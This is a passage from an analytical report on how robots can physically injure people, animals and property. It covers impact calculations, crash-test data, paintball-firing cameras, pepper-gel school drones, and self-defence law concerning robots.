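Both inputs to the formula are assumptions. If the foot hit an adult's head, the formula predicts a peak force of about 2,600 newtons, 20 times the pain limit for the head. If it hit the chest of someone free to recoil, the force would be about 1,300 newtons, nearly five times the limit for the chest. These forces are only rough estimates, because flesh and bone do not behave like a simple spring so far above the range of the pain tests.

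*Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deniz, Vega and colleagues, 2026) lists a maximum speed of 2.5 radians a second for each joint in the Unitree G1's arm. If the arm is 45 centimetres long, one joint turning at that speed moves the hand at about 1.1 metres a second. That is much slower than the assumed kick but still above the limit for an adult's head. Several joints turning together could move the hand faster. The listed speeds may also be suited to careful reaching, and a boxing program might exceed them.

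A fall involves more energy. When the 35-kilogram G1 falls over, its centre of mass might drop 0.65 metres, roughly half its height. With gravity at 9.81 metres per second squared, the fall releases:

35 × 9.81 × 0.65 = 223 joules, or about 220

The 220 joules is almost six times the energy of the kick and more than four times the roughly 49 joules carried by a 35-kilogram delivery robot at 6 kilometres an hour. A person underneath would absorb only part of it, since the floor and the robot's joints would absorb some.

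The peak force of a blow depends on how long the impact lasts as well as on its energy. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* describes a test in which engineers dropped a 5-kilogram weight from one metre, which also releases 49 joules. The peak force was 86.8 kilonewtons without padding and 11.2 kilonewtons with 12 millimetres of a material that stiffens on impact, because the padding spread the blow over a longer time. A humanoid's metal shin could therefore do much more harm than a padded one at the same speed.

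### Crash tests with adult and child dummies

The pain limits do not show how likely a faster blow is to injure someone. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, tested this at a car crash-test centre in Switzerland. They drove a wheeled mobility device into dummies at 1.0, 1.5 and about 3.1 metres a second. The device weighed 60 kilograms empty, about as much as some delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kilograms with a dummy passenger. The child dummy weighed 15 kilograms and was about a metre tall, and the adult dummy represented an average man.

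The top speed is the combined speed of a robot travelling at 6 kilometres an hour, the maximum for Starship's delivery robots, and a child running towards it at 1.5 metres a second.

| What the device hit | Device weight | Risk at 1.0 m/s | Risk at 1.5 m/s | Risk at 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head | 133 kg | Very low | Very low | 14% (serious head injury) |
| Child's chest | 60 kg | Not significant | Not significant | 32% (serious injury) |
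| Child's chest | 133 kg | Not significant | Not significant | 51% (serious injury) |
| Adult's lower leg | 133 kg | 8% (fracture) | 15% (fracture) | 33% (fracture) |

At the top speed, the child also had a 20% risk of a serious neck injury.

Speed affected the child's risk far more than the device's weight. Roughly doubling the speed raised the risk of a serious chest injury from negligible to between a third and a half. More than doubling the weight barely changed the peak force on the chest, which was 1.26 kilonewtons with the lighter device and 1.27 with the heavier one. This fits the formula, because the child was much lighter than either device. In a simulation of blows to a child's head, the robot's weight also made little difference above 20 kilograms.

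In the simulation, children aged 3 to 12 had a 5% risk of skull fracture when they and the robot collided at 1.41 metres a second. The G1 can walk at about 2 metres a second.

The slow impacts did little direct harm to the child dummy, but the fall afterwards could injure it. Its head hit the concrete hard enough to probably cause serious injury in 7 of 14 trials, as did the adult dummy's in 1 of 3. The paper also states that 70% of low-speed impacts and 66% of high-speed impacts could cause serious head injuries on the ground. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the trial counts, which give 8 in 17, or 47%. Either way, driving slowly did not make the fall safer. Dummies that folded up and landed on their shoulders avoided head injury.

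The falls are a worst case, because a dummy cannot step to catch its balance as a healthy adult often can. An older person might be less able to do so and more likely to break a bone. The percentages for children are less certain than they look, because Paez-Granados and Billard had to scale most injury risks from adult data. They also used dummies of only one child size and one adult size, and a flat nylon plate that spreads the force more widely than a robot's fist would.

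### Tests on humanoids

Published tests of humanoids have so far concentrated on damage to the robot. Meng and colleagues, for example, simulated more than 5,000 falls, none onto a person, and scored them by measures such as the peak force between the robot and the ground.

The engineers who tested the padding came closer to measuring harm to people. They had a 42-kilogram humanoid, the PM01 from the Chinese company EngineAI, hit a sandbag covered with pressure-sensitive film. The highest pressure was 19.4 megapascals with a bare arm and 8.0 with a padded one. The skull's pain limit of 130 newtons equals 1.3 megapascals when applied to one square centimetre. The padded arm still produced about six times that pressure, though a sandbag does not respond like a head. The team also pushed the robot over, and padding reduced the highest pressure on the floor from 122.8 megapascals to 71.6. Some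 of the researchers work for EngineAI, which has an interest in showing that its robots can be made safer.

Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired* that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued it for wrongful dismissal in November 2025. According to Futurism, he alleges that his tests of the Figure 02 humanoid measured impacts at 20 times the pain threshold. He also estimated that the robot could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

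These are claims by a former employee in a dispute with the company. The first is plausible, because the example kick above also reaches 20 times the pain limit for the head. The fracture estimate needs stronger evidence, such as the recorded forces and the shape and stiffness of whatever the robot hit.

Dummy tests of humanoids would need to cover falls as well as blows. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids by type. In the largest group, 18 events, a robot fell onto a person. Another 15 were blows from an arm or the torso, 13 involved movements caused by a perception error, and 10 involved a swinging leg. The events concern people who work with humanoids, including handing them tools and carrying loads with them, so the mix may differ for bystanders.

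### What a crowd adds

A crowd puts more people within a robot's reach. A limb that sweeps a half-circle with a radius of 0.8 metres covers:

½ × π × 0.8² = 1.0 square metre

A robot with a reach of 0.8 metres, swinging its limbs through a half-circle in front of it, sweeps about one square metre. In a crowd of two people per square metre, about two people would be standing in that area. The number grows with the square of the reach, so a robot with a reach of 1.2 metres would have four or five people in its sweep. If the smaller robot moves forward two metres while swinging its limbs, it covers another 3.2 square metres, where about six more people might be standing. These figures assume an evenly spread crowd. Spectators usually leave a gap round a performer, but people pushing from behind can close it.

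A stage can keep a robot away from spectators. The OECD entry on the Chengdu collision, in which a humanoid moved into the crowd and knocked down an elderly spectator, also records that a humanoid made by XPeng fell on a stage in Shenzhen. The entry mentions an injury only in Chengdu.

In a dense crowd, a person who sees a robot's arm coming may be unable to move away. Being trapped also increases the force of the impact, especially when the robot is heavy and the person is light. If a 180-kilogram patrol robot hits a 15-kilogram child who can be pushed away, the reduced mass is about 14 kilograms. If the child is against a wall, the reduced mass is 180 kilograms and the modeled peak force is 3.6 times as high. A row of spectators gives way more than a wall does, so the increase in a crowd would probably be smaller.

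*Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes a study in which a 200-kilogram robot moving at 2 and 6 kilometres an hour hit a child dummy fixed to a wall to represent a trapped child. Evidence from real crowds is less direct. A field test in *Pedestrian* (2025) found that dense foot traffic and narrow paths made conflicts between pedestrians and robots more likely. Slow robots caused congestion and fast ones made people more stressed, so slowing a robot down may prevent injuries but leave people less room to get away.

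A robot's kick can also hurt someone out of its reach by sending an object at them. If the illustrative leg hits a half-kilogram bottle, the bottle could leave at 6 metres a second and fly almost four metres, more than four times the robot's reach. Robots have kicked a drone in Pittsburgh and a remote control out of an engineer's hands, though neither incident is known to have hurt anyone. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* also counts 11 events with dropped objects or tools, but a dropped object usually lands close to the robot.

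The crash tests involved one dummy at a time, so they do not show what happens when someone falls in a crowd. People nearby might catch the person or fall too. A person on the ground also risks being stepped on, or being hit by the robot if it is still moving.

The evidence for panic is the weakest. The Macau case shows that a humanoid can frighten a person badly without touching her, and *Toward Machine Risk Perception* lists eight startle reactions among its 126 events. A startled person who steps back could trip or push a neighbour. These cases are much weaker evidence that a robot could set off a crowd crush, and none of the accounts of the eleven incidents discussed earlier describes one. A crush is still worth planning for at events with narrow exits, because it could hurt far more people than the robot could reach.

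### Animals

The best evidence on injuries to animals comes from robotic lawnmowers. They often run after dark, when hedgehogs are active. *Facing Danger* reports growing concern among people who care for injured hedgehogs that mowers are causing some of the wounds. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* tested 18 mowers and found that some models could injure or kill a hedgehog.

In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 mower models on hedgehogs that had died at rescue centres. They placed each body in up to six positions and sent a mower towards it at full speed with the blades turning. They scored the result from 0 (the mower turned away without contact) to 4 (an injury).

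Only one test scored 0, meaning that the mower appeared to detect the hedgehog without touching it. When the researchers repeated that test, the mower drove over the body. They suspect that the first time it had detected something larger, such as their camera. In every other test, the mower either had to touch the hedgehog to detect it or failed to detect it at all.

Seven of the 19 mower models had ultrasonic or radar sensors, so a distance sensor did not mean that a mower could detect a small animal. None had a camera, so the results cannot be applied directly to delivery robots, most of which have cameras. They are still a good reason to test delivery robots with animals instead of relying on a list of sensors.

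Detection by touch can be good enough if the first touch is gentle. Some mowers nudged the hedgehog and turned away, and four models caused no injuries or almost none. This would not work for a humanoid in the middle of a kick, because it would detect a person only by kicking them.

The risk of injury was highest for hedgehogs about 7 centimetres tall and lower for taller ones, perhaps because the front of the mower pushes a taller animal away before the blades reach it. Many live hedgehogs do not run away, although doing so would help. In an earlier experiment with a disarmed mower, hedgehogs most often stood with their snouts tucked in.

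Rasmussen and colleagues propose a safety test with artificial hedgehogs of two sizes and 60 trials with each size. A mower would fail if it caused a single injury, and it would be labelled "safe" only if it never drove over a dummy. Even 60 trials without an injury are compatible with a true injury rate of almost 5% per encounter, at 95% confidence, and a mower that runs every night could meet the same hedgehog many times. Two manufacturers, Husqvarna and STIHL, supplied mowers for the research, and most of the tests took place at Husqvarna's headquarters, so it would be useful to repeat them at an independent site.

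This report has no comparable evidence on injuries to dogs and cats from humanoids or patrol robots. A dog is easier to detect than a hedgehog but may run up to the robot or bite it. The force limits for people offer little guidance for these animals because they come from human pain tests.

### Damage to property

Robots can also damage property without detecting it. In July 2025, a Unitree H1 thrashed during a test and brought down a crane, narrowly missing technicians, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025). The entry gives no established cause. If it is accurate, the crane probably endangered the technicians more than the robot's limbs did.

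Landymore reports that Gruendel also alleges a malfunctioning Figure robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a deep gash in the steel door. The gash suggests a hard blow on a small area, but it is a poor measure of what the same punch would do to a person, because a skull is not a thin sheet like a refrigerator door.

Repeated falls can damage even a hard floor. In the padding tests, an unpadded robot elbow dropped 40 times from one metre cracked and dented the concrete, while a padded one left no visible mark. In a shop, a falling humanoid might hit a glass display case, and the broken glass could cut people the robot never touched.

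## Machines that use force on a detected threat

In the incidents and tests described so far, nobody meant the robot to hurt the person it struck. But a few companies sell or plan machines designed to hit, spray or disorient people. The two best documented are a camera that fires paintballs, which probably never reached a customer, and a system of remotely piloted drones operating in at least one American school.

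### A camera that fires paintballs

In April 2024 the Slovenian startup OZ-IT announced PaintCam Eve, a home security camera with a built-in gun that fires paintballs or tear gas pellets. Popular Science's *Startup pitches a paintball-armed, AI-powered home security camera* describes a promotional video in which the camera tells a stranger to leave, gives him five seconds and automatically fires at his chest.

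PaintCam's owner sets a warning zone and an action zone, according to *Paintball Shooting Security Camera Targets and Fires Pellets at Intruders* (Shandil, 2025). An unfamiliar face near the warning zone triggers a spoken warning and the countdown. The camera also has a warning laser, according to Global News. If the person stays, the camera either fires or leaves the decision to the owner. Its listing on Product Hunt, a website for new products, says that it works "autonomously or with your approval".

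In automatic mode, the owner controls the camera mainly through its settings. However, if a stranger appears beside someone the camera recognizes, it prompts the owner to decide whether to shoot, according to TNW's *Intruders beware* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reports that the camera keeps operating on its own during an internet outage, when an owner away from home presumably could not stop it from shooting.

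Like SafeGuard's identity check, face recognition identifies people without detecting their intent, so it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar courier or a child fetching a ball from a burglar. Popular Science also notes that only the most expensive of the three planned versions appeared to include face recognition. Owners of the cheaper versions might have had to switch the gun off whenever a friend visited.

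The countdown could correct some of these errors, since most harmless people would leave. But someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers only seven metres in five seconds, and a toddler, a deaf visitor or a dog would not understand the warning. The camera would treat each of them as an intruder who had refused to go. The warning also seems inconsistent with the company's marketing. On its sales page, PaintCam's *Eve*, the company promises to greet intruders "not with a gentle chime but with a well-aimed volley".

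The same page gives a range of 98 feet (about 30 metres) and claims that only the intended target gets marked. A typical paintball weighs about 3 grams and leaves a sporting gun at up to about 90 metres a second, with about 12 joules of energy at that speed. It would then need at least a third of a second to cover 30 metres, and a walking person moves about half a metre in that time. Paintball players wear masks because a hit can blind an eye, but a visitor at the garden gate won't be wearing one. The owner can disable the gun, but PaintCam's sales pages give no rule for when the camera stops firing at someone who has fallen or is running away.

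PaintCam raised $86,247 from 60 backers, according to its page on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo. Of these backers, 57 had paid through another platform by June 2024. The company offered its cheapest model on Indiegogo for $1,385 and estimated that it would ship in December 2024. In January 2025, when the company showed the camera at the CES electronics fair, Shandil reported that shipping was expected early that year. The Indiegogo page still described the product as a prototype in 2025, and there is no public report of a customer receiving one, so the company probably never delivered the camera to its backers.

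In *Intelligent bear deterrence system based on computer vision*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) report a 30-day field trial of an automatic bear deterrent in Zadoi County, in the Chinese province of Qinghai. The system drove off bears three times and never activated by mistake. At 95% confidence, that record is still compatible with one false activation every ten days, and the three successes do not show how many bears the system missed. The area was also remote, so fewer harmless visitors would pass than in a front garden.

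### Drones in American schools

Campus Guardian Angel, a system from the Texas company Mithril Defense, relies far more on people. The company keeps pizza-sized drones in boxes at each school, and its pilots fly them from a control room in Austin.

Staff start the drone response with an app or a panic button, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) reports that a camera with weapon-detection software can also start it. Other accounts mention only staff, but the gun-detection company ZeroEyes has described pairing its software with piloted drones at Godby High School in Tallahassee, one of the schools in the programme. If a camera can start the response, the software could mistake a harmless object for a gun and send drones into a corridor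 before anyone in the building has seen a weapon.

Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes how the control room divides the work. A threat tracker looks for and follows the armed person, while a colleague picks the most useful views from the school's cameras. One pilot finds the school's own police officer, which should make the drones less likely to attack that officer. The team also includes a tactical commander, typically someone who has rescued hostages, and four liaisons who talk to the police, teachers and whoever raised the alarm.

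In CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*, Mithril's chief executive, Justin Marston, said the drones use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and a pilot can ram the attacker at 60 miles (97 kilometres) an hour as a last resort. The siren is part of the attack and, unlike PaintCam's countdown, does not give the person time to surrender. But the drones carry two-way audio, so a pilot could order someone to drop a weapon.

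According to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, Mithril will ask the local police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency. The pilot also decides when to stop using force, and has to recognise over a video link that a person has surrendered or can no longer shoot. Each drone's battery lasts 10 to 15 minutes, and other drones can follow it.

Mithril calls the drones non-lethal, but ramming could cause serious injury. A comparable indoor drone from another American company, Brecourt Solutions, weighs about 1.3 kilograms, according to Centrum.cz's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?*. At 97 kilometres an hour, or 27 metres a second, a drone of that weight would have an energy of:

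½ × 1.3 × 27² = 474 joules, or about 470

This is more than twelve times the energy of the humanoid's kick in the earlier example, though breaking the drone would absorb some of it. Jacobs reports in *Florida school to deploy security drones designed to stop school shooters mid-attack* that Marston acknowledged bystanders could be injured. DroneXL points out that pepper gel can also affect other people in a poorly ventilated corridor.

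Brecourt is developing a drone that would target the gun instead of the person, flying into the weapon and releasing small magnets to jam its moving parts. If the system mistook a child's toy for a gun, the drone would still fly into the child's hands. The company says it has jammed several types of gun in tests, but no independent results are public. It hopes to sell the device by the end of 2027.

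Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 pupils, was the first school to install Campus Guardian Angel. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reported that the school planned to have 39 drones in place for the 2026–27 school year. The system went live there in the autumn. Florida also chose Godby High School and Boyd H. Anderson High School, near Fort Lauderdale. John Adams Academy, a charter school in Colorado, is paying for its own drones.

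Georgia is funding drone trials at five high schools until June 2027. WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings* lists them as Coffee County, Gainesville, River Ridge, Statesboro and Troup County. Troup County replaced a school that declined to take part.

Police1 reported in October 2026 that at least five schools on the list did not yet have working drones. Boyd H. Anderson's district said it had not authorised any specific capability, including pepper spray. Marston confirmed that nobody had ever used the drones in an actual school shooting.

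### A simulated attack on Columbine

The best available evidence that a machine can slow down a gunman comes from virtual reality. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg (2025) asked university students and staff to play a school shooter in a replica of Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 massacre. Participants wore a headset, walked with devices strapped to their shoes, and had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as they could.

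The participants, whose average age was 23.5, were all men because nearly all school shooters are male. Of the 172 who took part, 22 did not finish, seven of them because of emotional discomfort. That left 150, or about 30 in each of five groups.

Four of the groups faced a wheeled robot on each of the two floors, which moved 30% faster than the participant walked. In three of these groups, the robot raced to where a program predicted the participant would be five seconds later. It did nothing else in one group, used a siren and flashing lights in another, and added puffs of smoke in the third. In the fourth group, the robot used the siren, lights and smoke but followed five metres behind the participant. McClurg recorded the number of victims, the shots fired and the share of time each man spent looking at the robot.

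| Robot | Average number of victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | – |
| Races ahead, no signals | 32.1 | −9% |
| Races ahead, siren and lights | 29.2 | −17% |
| Follows, siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |
| Races ahead, siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |

The most disruptive robot clearly reduced shootings, preventing between 9 and 24 per attack (95% confidence interval, 30 participants per group). The evidence for robots in general is weaker. The four robot groups together had 25.5% fewer victims than the group without robots. If the robots had no effect, a difference at least this large would have a 0.8% chance of occurring (p = 0.008). Correcting for the number of comparisons in the study raised the p-value to 0.057, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

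Most of the reduction in victims seems to have come from the smoke. Adding it to the siren and lights cut the number of victims by more than a third, and this result held after the correction. The difference between a robot with only a siren and lights and no robot at all was small enough to be chance. This matters for the school drones, which also have sirens and strobes but use pepper gel instead of smoke.

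The gaze measurements make it doubtful that distraction explains the result. Participants looked at the robot 12.9% of the time when it had a siren and lights, and 10.1% when it also released smoke, yet the smoke group shot far fewer people. McClurg suggests that the smoke overloaded participants' perception and made the robot harder to track. But the smoke may have hidden the victims, in which case smoke machines on the ceiling might have worked nearly as well. The study had no group with smoke but no robot, so it cannot separate these explanations.

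The comparison itself is also open to some doubt, because the paper describes the group without robots both as part of the study and as coming from an earlier one. If it came from an earlier study, participants were not randomly assigned to face a robot, and differences in recruitment or payment could have affected the results.

McClurg argues that the role-play is realistic because an earlier study found that role-play participants resembled real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. That supports the realism of the simulation without robots, but it does not show that a real gunman would respond to a robot as the participants did, and he might shoot it first.

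The study did not test whether such a robot would harm innocent people. The simulated robots always knew where the shooter was and had no sensor errors or delays. No condition included a false alarm, so a robot could not chase the wrong person. McClurg lists false alarms among the ethical risks and proposes to study whether smoke slows people trying to escape. In a real corridor, the smoke might also hide the attacker from the police.

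### Police robots and remote force

Police have used robots for more extreme force, but under closer human control. *Regulating Police Robots*, a 2023 survey by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, sorts police robots by how much they can do alone. The least autonomous are bomb-disposal robots that an operator steers throughout, sometimes with automatic collision avoidance. Other robots drive to a chosen place while someone watches and can override them. The most autonomous are patrol robots that can follow a route without supervision.

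The best-known use of force by a robot involved a remotely controlled machine. In 2016, after negotiations broke down, Dallas police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman. That same year, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded man. Police outside the United States have used robots equipped with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs.

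Isaacs and colleagues wrote that robotic force was still rare but that American police forces were pressing for it. San Francisco approved a policy on robots that could use force, then withdrew it after a public backlash. In 2022, Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced a Taser-armed drone as an answer to mass shootings. DroneXL reports that nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned and that the company scrapped the project, while Isaacs and colleagues say it was paused.

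Axon later bought a company whose drones can carry a device that fires five bursts of noise at 165 decibels. A handgun produces about 140 decibels, so the device's sound pressure is almost 18 times as high. Everyone in the room would hear it, not just the suspect.

Dallas is a poor precedent for the school drones in one respect. Officers who have been negotiating with a man already know who he is and have had time to consider what to do. A pilot who reaches a school corridor 15 seconds after an alert may have neither advantage.

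### How much speed is worth

The argument for the drones depends on how quickly shootings end. Marston says that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, and that police usually take minutes to arrive. Mithril aims to launch a drone within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate them within 60. If the drones meet these targets, they could save lives that even a prompt police response would not.

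Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant whom Blad interviewed, doubts that this would be possible in a real attack. Gunmen have moved very quickly in past shootings, and when several teachers press their alert buttons, it is hard to tell where the attacker is. Drones can break some windows but cannot fly through closed doors. Schools close doors in a lockdown, so the drones would work better in corridors than in the rooms where people are hiding.

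Marston cites the 2022 massacre in Uvalde, Texas, as his inspiration. Police there waited more than an hour to enter a classroom where a gunman was killing children, so the delay that mattered was much longer than a few seconds. Sending in a drone first might have removed their reason for waiting, because nobody is hurt if a gunman shoots a drone. But the drone could have entered only if someone had opened the door or the pilot had found a breakable window.

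### What a human check adds

Both Mithril and its critics treat the pilot's judgement as crucial. The table shows who or what carries out each step in the three systems.

| Step | PaintCam Eve, automatic mode | Campus Guardian Angel | Simulated school robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Camera | School staff, and a camera in one account | Assumed alarm |
| Verification | Camera, or the owner if a known face is also present | Control-room team | None, as the robot always knows where the shooter is |
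| Warning | Camera | Pilot | No separate warning |
| Force | Camera | Pilot | Robot, by obstruction and smoke |
| Termination | No published rule, though the owner can disable the gun | Pilot | End of the five-minute session |

A human check is more useful when the reviewer approves real threats much more often than false alarms. Suppose that one alert in 100 is real, which is about the highest rate consistent with Baltimore County's experience with gun-detection software. If a reviewer approves 95% of real threats and 2% of false alarms, an approved alert has a 32% chance of being real. If haste raises the approval rate for false alarms to 20%, that chance falls to about 5%. These error rates are invented, and an alert from a teacher who has seen a gun would be much more likely to be real even before review. Still, the example shows that rushing can remove most of the benefit of a check,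 even though a human still makes the decision.

In the Kenwood High School case, three officials took up to two minutes to review the image of a teenager with a crisp packet and cancel the alert. A drone that met Mithril's targets would have incapacitated him about a minute before they finished. Mithril's team could probably decide faster and on better evidence, because it would have live video and would be waiting for the call. However, Omnilert's staff, whose job was to review such images, had approved this one.

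The pilot can pick the wrong person even when the alert is real. Curtis Lavarello, who leads the consultancy School Safety Advocacy Council, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a drone might target a fleeing student, or that a pilot might mistake a police officer for the attacker. He thought the second error was more likely after a false alarm from a teacher, because the only armed person in view may then be an officer. Deputies in Deltona's county have trained with the pilots, which should help the pilots recognize officers they know. An off-duty officer who runs in with a pistol would be harder to identify.

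Small delays also matter more at high speed. If the video reaches Austin a fifth of a second late, a drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour is already 4.4 metres beyond where the pilot sees it, and a pupil could step out of a classroom during that delay.

Remote control removes one cause of bad decisions, the operator's fear for their own safety. An officer facing a possible gunman may shoot because waiting could be fatal, whereas a pilot in Austin can fly closer and look again. But Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argues, in a comment relayed by DroneXL, that people will overuse force if it is easy and carries no risk for them. Both effects are plausible. The pilot is also still under pressure, because pupils could die during a delay.

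Pilots can lessen the effect of this pressure by launching a drone immediately and using its camera to check the alert on the way. A drone launched by mistake does little harm if it is only used to observe. Mithril's targets allow 45 seconds between reaching the attacker and incapacitating them. Spending ten of those seconds confirming that the person has a gun and is not an officer would slow the response, but it would make the pilot less likely to attack a fleeing pupil or an officer by mistake.

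Public accounts of the system give no error rates for its pilots, so how well they do this is unknown. Mithril hires former soldiers, SWAT officers and drone racers, some as young as 18, and has them practise in real and simulated buildings. Campus Security Today's *Schools Test Nonlethal Drones to Counter Active Shooters* reports that Mithril will also certify pilots at a centre in Arkansas. A useful test there would include scenarios with attackers, armed officers, pupils holding phones and false alarms, without telling the pilots which to expect.

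The school trials are unlikely to show whether the drones stop gunmen. Blad reports that Education Week counted 13 shootings with injuries or deaths at American schools by 21 May 2026. That suggests about 30 a year among roughly 100,000 public schools, or one about every 370 years across nine schools with average risk. Florida plans to measure response times, count violent incidents and ask whether people feel safer. It could learn more by also recording every launch and every cancelled alert, because mistakes are likely to occur long before a shooting.

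## Whether a robot may use force in defence

Using force to protect people, property and the robot itself must be considered separately, because the law of self-defence gives far more weight to a person's safety than to property, and a robot is legally property. A pilot who rams a gunman with a drone to protect pupils is defending people, and a camera that fires paintballs at a trespasser to protect a house is defending property. A robot could also use force to protect itself, for example by shoving a teenager who is kicking it.

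### The legal tests and a machine's probabilities

Pennsylvania's criminal code has separate sections for protecting oneself, other people and property. A person may use force in self-protection if they reasonably believe it is immediately necessary against someone else's unlawful force "on the present occasion". In *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) name two main principles in American self-defence law: a reasonable belief in imminent physical harm and a proportionate response. Pennsylvania's code also requires necessity, so a person may not use force if something milder would do.

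These tests concern what a person believes. A robot has only scores and thresholds, so a court would presumably look at the people who built, configured or deployed it.

A frightened man who mistakes a phone for a gun may still have held a reasonable belief, because courts consider what he knew at the time. This leniency is hard to extend to a company that chose the alarm threshold months earlier and could have measured its errors. When real threats are rare, most alarms are false, as the earlier example of an intruder detector showed. A company that programmed its robots to strike at such alarms could work out beforehand that nearly everyone they hit would be innocent. A policy that repeats this mistake thousands of times is therefore probably unreasonable.

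Harm is imminent when it is happening or about to happen. Correctly detecting a weapon does not establish this, because an armed person may not be attacking anyone. The robot would also need evidence of what the person is about to do.

Whether force is necessary depends on the alternatives to it. Outside the home and workplace, Pennsylvania generally does not allow people to use deadly force if they know they could retreat in complete safety, with an exception for some people who face an armed attacker. A shove is not usually deadly force, but it must still be necessary, which would be hard to show if the robot could have rolled away.

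Even a gentle push may be disproportionate, because a robot cannot control how the person falls. In the crash tests described earlier, a child dummy's head hit the floor hard enough to probably cause serious injury in half the trials.

### A robot that protects itself

Pennsylvania defines unlawful force as force against a person, whereas kicking a robot may be a crime against its owner's property. If the robot shoves the person who kicked it, its owner is in effect using a device to protect property, which has stricter limits than self-defence.

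Zhu and colleagues likewise argue that a robot has no intrinsic right of self-preservation. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, writes in *Policing Police Robots* that if robots are merely property, even a police robot should not defend itself against a human attacker. She considers the question open because some scholars want to make cruelty to robots a crime, as cruelty to animals already is. She suggests that a robot might use proportionate, non-lethal force with a human's approval. But a law against cruelty to robots would only give the police a reason to arrest the teenager, without allowing the robot to hit him.

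Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) want robots to defend people, but in *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* they exclude robots that defend only themselves, because robots can be repaired or replaced. Force to protect a robot that is keeping a patient alive would be different, but its purpose would be to protect the patient.

### The pedestrian followed at night

A person who feels threatened by a robot has much wider rights to use force in defence than a robot has. Zhu and colleagues describe each self-defence case by who poses the threat, who defends and who is defended, in that order. Fighting off a mugger is (human, human, self), and fending off a robot is (robot, human, self).

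In the main example, a tired person is walking home alone at night. A robot follows quietly at a constant distance, which its designers intended as good manners. It then finds enough room on the pavement, speeds up and passes on the left.

Suppose the robot starts three metres behind a pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres a second, and speeds up to 6 kilometres an hour, the top speed of a Starship delivery robot. It gains about 0.27 metres a second, so the pedestrian can hear something catching up with them in the dark for about 11 seconds before it draws level.

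While the robot keeps its distance, the pedestrian may be afraid, but throwing a brick at it would be hard to justify because no harm is imminent. Once it speeds up towards them, they may reasonably but wrongly believe that it is about to hit them. A kick that wrecks the robot could then be proportionate, because it destroys only property. After the robot has passed and is moving away, the pedestrian no longer has the right to kick it, because the threat is over.

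Zhu and colleagues are a little too confident in concluding that self-defence would be justified in this example. A jury might view a lit delivery robot that passes the same houses every evening differently from a dark, unfamiliar four-legged machine. The court cases they rely on also concern fights between people.

They also argue that courts should ask less of someone who defends themselves against a robot than against a human, because people cannot yet interpret what robots do. In *Rowe v. United States*, a man who had kicked someone regained his right to self-defence by stepping back, which showed he was withdrawing. Robots have no equally well-understood way of backing down. In another of the paper's examples, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and enters its safe mode by sitting down. The startled person has a split second to interpret the movement and may find it more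 alarming than the bump.

Having robots copy human manners may not help either. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but trusted a human more when the human approached slowly. If that result holds on a dark street, the quiet approach meant to be polite would make people trust the robot in the main example less. The case for a lower standard should weaken as robots become familiar, though, because a mistake about a delivery robot is less reasonable after a hundred encounters than at the first.

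*Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (Froomkin and Colangelo, 2015) had already considered people's rights against robots, including how hard someone may shove an office robot that rolls over their foot. Their summary of an earlier draft, *Self-defense against overflying drones* (The Volokh Conspiracy), explains that force that would be unreasonable against a human will often be reasonable against a robot. If only property is in danger, the defender generally may not do more damage than that property is worth. Smashing a $13,500 humanoid to save a $300 bicycle would therefore probably be unreasonable, but pushing the robot aside would not.

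Shooting at a drone in a city also puts other people at risk, so Froomkin and Colangelo think it is unlikely to be reasonable unless the drone endangers a person or perhaps some uniquely valuable object. Ryan Calo, another scholar of robot law, says in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?* that courts generally disapprove of people taking the law into their own hands, including by destroying drones.

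Froomkin and Colangelo worry that some people will be too quick to destroy robots, and that courts will excuse them because nobody can tell what an unfamiliar robot can do. They propose a complete ban on armed robots in the United States, along with markings that show each robot's capabilities. A ban would also protect harmless robots, because if one guard robot in 50 carries pepper spray and all 50 look alike, it is more reasonable to fear the other 49.

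A robot programmed to defend itself would make the night-time encounter much worse. The pedestrian kicks it, its software correctly registers a blow, and the robot shoves them, which gives them a better reason to fear it than they had before. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies publicly promise to put a person's physical well-being above the robot's, even if the robot is destroyed. A company could not honestly make that promise about a robot that uses force to defend itself.

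### Devices that protect property

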